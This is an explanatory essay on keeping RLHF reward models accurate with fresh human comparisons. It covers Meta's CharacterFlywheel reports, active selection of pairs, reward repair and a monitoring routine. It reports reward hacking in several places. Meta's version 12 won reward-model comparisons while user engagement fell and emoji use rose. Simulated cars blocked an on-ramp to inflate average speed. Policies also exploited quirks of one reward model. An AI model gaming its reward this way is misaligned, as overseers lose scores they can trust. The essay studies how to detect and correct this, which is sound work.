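More comparisons of old answers may not make the reward model accurate on new ones. Suppose the true quality of an answer with $n$ sentences is $n - n^2/8$, which rises up to four sentences and then falls. The shop's first model writes one to three sentences. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per sentence will learn from these answers to add about 0.5 points per sentence. It then scores an eight-sentence answer 2.5 points above a three-sentence one, although the longer answer is about 1.9 points worse. A million more comparisons of one- to three-sentence answers would leave the estimate at about 0.5 points per sentence.

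*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which outputs it learned from. As the policy moves away from those outputs, the fit gets worse, even with unlimited old data. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), reward models are also poorly calibrated at high scores, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common.

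### From a steady stream to large batches

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the agent all at the same time. They asked for comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the training time so far, so each doubling of training time brought the same number of new comparisons. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward early on and still covered its later behavior.

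Updating a language model after every few judgments is too expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) therefore describes collecting feedback in a few large batches. Each round updates the policy, samples pairs of answers from it, and collects preferences on all of them. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) provides a public recipe for this kind of cycle, because the companies that had used it had not released their data and training details.

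Anthropic was one of those companies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained their reward models and policies about once a week and had crowdworkers talk to and judge the new policies. To check that the fresh data caused the improvement, they trained two policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other used the same number, divided equally among early models, an intermediate stage and the latest policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is some of the best evidence for fresh feedback, because people made the judgments and the amount of data was the same.

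People's choices also became harder to predict as the models improved. The final reward model matched them 74% of the time on answers from the early models, 70% on the intermediate ones and 67% on the latest. Lower accuracy on new data can therefore reflect subtler differences between answers rather than a worse reward model.

### Meta's production cycle

The fullest recent account of repeated collection is the CharacterFlywheel report from March 2026, in which Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of Meta's character chat models. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

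1. The company releases a version to internal testers or the public and records the conversations.
2. Software removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. It also balances the sample, for example by limiting any one character to 3% of conversations.
3. Annotators compare replies and rewrite bad ones.
4. The developers retrain the reward models on all the comparisons collected so far.
5. They fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on the best-scoring sampled replies and other data, make small fixes with DPO, and finish with reinforcement learning.
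6. They test the result on separate prompts, then give it to about 10% of users for a week and compare them with a control group.

The table shows why step 4 has to be repeated. It gives each reward model's accuracy on four batches of comparisons between replies in finished conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
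| September 23, 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model's accuracy dropped to between 0.56 and 0.58 on later batches, about the level of the untrained reward models in the three-rater experiment, though those were tested on different data. On comparisons from live chats, it did no better than guessing, at 0.500 to 0.513. Each retraining raised accuracy on the newest batch of finished conversations by 12 to 17 percentage points, with almost no loss on older batches.

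The September model's accuracy fell within a month and then stayed level. If the policy's gradual drift were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Some of the drop probably reflects other differences between batches, such as the mix of users, characters and annotators. Fresh comparisons help in either case, but the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from training itself.

#### Recent prompts

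In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (how much active users used the product) and 1.6% more breadth (how regularly people used it). Because the experiment tested fresh prompts rather than fresh ratings, a developer may get part of the benefit without paying any raters.

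Old conversations can also pass on an old model's habits. When the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying emojis from earlier turns.

#### Version 12

Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured how often their reward models rated the new version's replies above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic. When real users tried it, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had become very good at getting high scores from a reward model without becoming more engaging. It also used far more emojis than most other versions.

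The developers then limited the reward model's win rate to 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and engagement rose again in the next three versions. A single clear failure is little evidence for an exact limit, but the disagreement between the two kinds of traffic would have been a useful warning under any limit.

All these results measure engagement. They are good evidence that a reward model needs regular updates to keep tracking its target, but they don't show that pursuing engagement was good for users.

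### Which outputs to send to raters

The simplest method is to choose at random from the current model's answers. Active selection instead tries to find the comparisons that will be most informative for the reward model. Liu and colleagues treat this as an experimental design problem, in which each new comparison depends on the feedback collected so far.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison's information about the gap between two scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0475 when 95% of raters would prefer the same answer, so the even choice is about five times as informative. But raters would also split evenly between two identical greetings, and their choices would teach us nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models and looked for pairs on which the models' predictions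 differed. A pair is probably a real tie if all three models predict 50%, but if they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, a rater's answer would help show which prediction is more accurate.

Several studies make a case for selection:

- Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament, a format in which players meet opponents with similar records, and paired outputs by how much they expected to learn. With few judgments available, this did significantly better than the other methods they tried, including random pairs.
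- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on how many comparisons its selection method needs. To make the proof possible, the researchers froze the language model and trained only the final scoring layer, which leaves out the changes inside a network during full training.
- *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) offers a way to build datasets with fewer labels, by keeping an updated estimate of each response's quality and using it to choose the next pair.

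The evidence against selection comes from similar settings. Some of Christiano and colleagues' agents did worse when comparisons were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a newer method on 12 simulated control tasks, and on two of them active selection did much worse than random choice. A program supplied the labels in its main experiments. Crowdworkers' labels caused further difficulty, probably because the workers didn't all want the same thing. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a rule that selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters pairs by the gap in reward, using the same number of labels for each. Random choice was a strong baseline. A capable model's own answers may already be varied and relevant enough that careful selection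 adds little.

Selection also depends on the reward models that the new labels are supposed to correct. If all three reward models overrate long answers, they will agree about them, and no rater will see the mistake. Nie and colleagues had a related problem when they chose the prompts with the lowest average scores for reinforcement learning. This gave them four times too many role-play and romantic chats, because longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality. They switched to prompts whose sampled replies differed most in score.

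Random choice is the sensible default for the shop. If experts are scarce, the shop could choose half of each batch actively, but the other half should stay random, because it can't use a batch of only difficult cases to measure how well the reward model does on ordinary ones.

#### What to compare the new answer with

Training also makes a model's answers more alike, so two samples from the current version may hardly differ. Bai and colleagues kept several versions in use at once to preserve variety. Nie and colleagues drew replies from a pool of models and filtered the reply pairs by differences in length and emoji count, so the reward model wouldn't rely on those features.

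In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) explain how comparing the current model only with itself can waste judgments. Suppose answer A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. Some exploration methods favor answers whose value relative to A is uncertain, so they produce B and C. Raters then compare B with C, which leaves the gap to A just as uncertain, so the method keeps producing them. Li and Yan prove that, in a case like this, one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying clearly below the best policy for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 comparisons.

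Always comparing with the original model causes a different problem. If the original's answers are poor, the new answer wins every time, and raters reveal little about how to improve the model further. Li and Yan propose comparing answers from the previous and current versions instead. They prove that the average loss per round then shrinks toward zero, but only for a fixed list of answers to a single question. The shop could adopt this at no extra cost, since the same comparisons would also show whether the new version is an improvement.

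### Repairing a reward

A reward that is mostly right may need only a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the existing reward $r_{\text{old}}$ and learn an amount $g$ to add to it:

1. Train a policy on $r_{\text{old}} + g$, with $g$ starting at zero.
2. Collect attempts from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be an older or simpler one.
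3. Ask which is better in pairs made up of one attempt from each.
4. Fit $g$ to all the comparisons so far and repeat.

In step 4 they minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{old}}+g) + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{old reward right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{old reward wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

where $\tau_w$ is the preferred attempt and $\tau_l$ the rejected one. The first term is the usual preference loss. The second discourages changes where the old reward already ranked the pair correctly. The third applies where it ranked the pair wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred attempt's reward. If the shop's old reward puts the 30-day answer above the 14-day answer, the method will therefore mainly lower the score of the 30-day answer, instead of raising the other. This suits the common case in which a policy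 exploits something the reward overvalues. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as comparisons accumulate, in case the assumption is wrong.

One of the four test tasks was controlling self-driving cars near a highway on-ramp. The original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the cars learned to block the ramp so that traffic already on the highway could go faster. After two corrections, the method matched the best alternative on this task and beat all the alternatives on the other three, which were managing a pandemic, giving insulin and watering tomatoes in a small grid world.

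Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which is fewer than learning a reward from scratch requires but still a lot for a person to make. At one minute per comparison, a round would take a person 6 to 104 hours, and judging a long attempt could easily take more than a minute. A program made all the judgments, and none of the tasks involved a language model. A repaired reward can also go out of date. In the insulin task, training against it for longer eventually made the results worse.

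### When old comparisons are good enough

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a fixed set of comparisons can be enough to find the best answer. The expected loss from choosing the highest-scoring answer falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about twice as many comparisons. Earlier guarantees, which cover the probabilities of all the answers and not just the choice of the best one, would require about 100 times as many. Kang also shows that simple online collection, with no special effort to explore, keeps the total loss below a fixed limit however long it runs.

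This result is compatible with the argument that even unlimited old data can mislead, because the two make different assumptions. Kang assumes that the reward model can represent people's true preferences exactly, that the best answer is better than the next best by a clear margin, and that the original model can already produce that best answer. The reward model that counts sentences fails the first condition, so Kang's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Real reward models are much more flexible, but nobody can verify that they meet the condition. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge evidence that online training often gives better results, but they defend further work on offline methods.

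Old comparisons are therefore most likely to be enough when the policy changes little, for example because of a strong KL penalty, or when the shop wants to fix one clear error that the old answers contain. A judgment that 14 days is right and 30 is wrong still holds after the model's tone changes.

Old data is also worth keeping after new data arrives. In the example about length, a reward model fitted only to answers of six to ten sentences would subtract about one point per sentence and push the policy toward one-sentence answers. Training on both sets counteracts this, though a reward model that could fit a curve would be better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* lists the options as using only the latest batch, combining all batches or sampling from them. Nie and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both combined old and new data.

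The exception is a change in what counts as a good answer. If the shop extends its refund period to 30 days in January, all the comparisons that favored 14 days become wrong, and the shop should remove them or have them judged again.

### Changing the instructions between batches

New instructions can make two batches of feedback contradict each other. Suppose the shop first tells raters to favor detailed answers, and they choose the longer answer in 70% of 3,000 comparisons. It then asks for brief answers, and they choose the longer one in 30% of the next 3,000. In the combined data, the longer answer wins half the time, so the reward model learns that length doesn't matter, which matches neither set of instructions.

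Nie and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions nearly constant, and they believe this is why new batches didn't lower accuracy on old ones. This is plausible, but they didn't compare it with changing the instructions. They still made targeted changes, such as adjusting the guidelines after version 12 to reduce emojis.

Sometimes the original instructions need to change. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and choose the more harmful of two. The model could learn from the resulting data what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and early policies overused stock advice such as recommending therapy. The researchers planned to ask for the best reply instead, although in early trials some workers had been confused by having to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful answer, and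 had made mistakes.

When the shop has to change its instructions, it should ask raters to judge a few hundred old pairs again under the new ones. If the new choices match the old ones about as often as they do when people repeat a judgment under the same instructions, the old data is still usable. If not, the shop can drop the affected comparisons or include the instructions in the reward model's prompt. Because the answers in the old pairs haven't changed, judging them again also shows whether the reward model's accuracy is falling because of the new instructions or because the answers it scores have changed.

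### A routine for the shop

Published experiments don't give a standard batch size. Bai and colleagues' controlled test used about 15,000 comparisons from each stage, while Ye and Benton added 1,500 to 10,000 gradings at fixed intervals. The shop can start with a small test instead:

1. After a round of training, draw 300 pairs at random, each with one answer from the current version and one from the previous version, and have raters judge them. At a minute each, this takes five hours.
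2. Check how often the existing reward model predicts the raters' choices. With 300 pairs, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a fall from 72% to 57% is unmistakable, while a fall to 69% could be chance.
3. If accuracy has held up and raters prefer the new version, continue training without a larger batch.
4. If accuracy has clearly fallen, collect perhaps 1,000 more comparisons and fit the reward model once with half of them and once with all. If the second half still improves accuracy on the 300 test pairs, collect more. Keep those pairs out of training until the next test set replaces them.

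Between these tests, the shop can watch for cheaper warning signs. None of them proves that something is wrong.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model prefers the new version more than 65% of the time | Training fixed a common mistake | Ask people to compare a sample |
| Two reward models disagree about the new version | They learned from different groups of users | Compare people's choices within each group |
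| Length, emojis or a stock phrase suddenly increases | Users have started asking for something different | Run both versions on the same prompts |
| Accuracy on new comparisons falls | The instructions or the raters changed | Have raters judge old pairs again |

The 65% limit would give a false alarm if the old version stated the wrong refund limit 80% of the time and the new one never did. A perfect judge would prefer the new version in those 80% of cases and in half of the rest, for a total of 90%.

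To check for the second sign, Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy with one model and used the other only for checking. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. This method detects a policy that exploits peculiarities of one half of the data, but not a mistake that both halves share, such as a general preference for confident answers. People therefore still have to judge some outputs.

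If people confirm a warning, the shop should stop that training run, return to the last version they preferred and collect new comparisons before continuing. It can stop collecting large batches once training the reward model on a new random sample no longer improves its predictions for that sample, and people no longer prefer the newest version to the previous one. Meta had not reached that point by December 2024, when retraining still raised accuracy on the newest batch from 0.619 to 0.742. Even after it stops collecting large batches, the shop should repeat the 300-pair test from time to time, because its customers will ask about new products and its refund policy may change.
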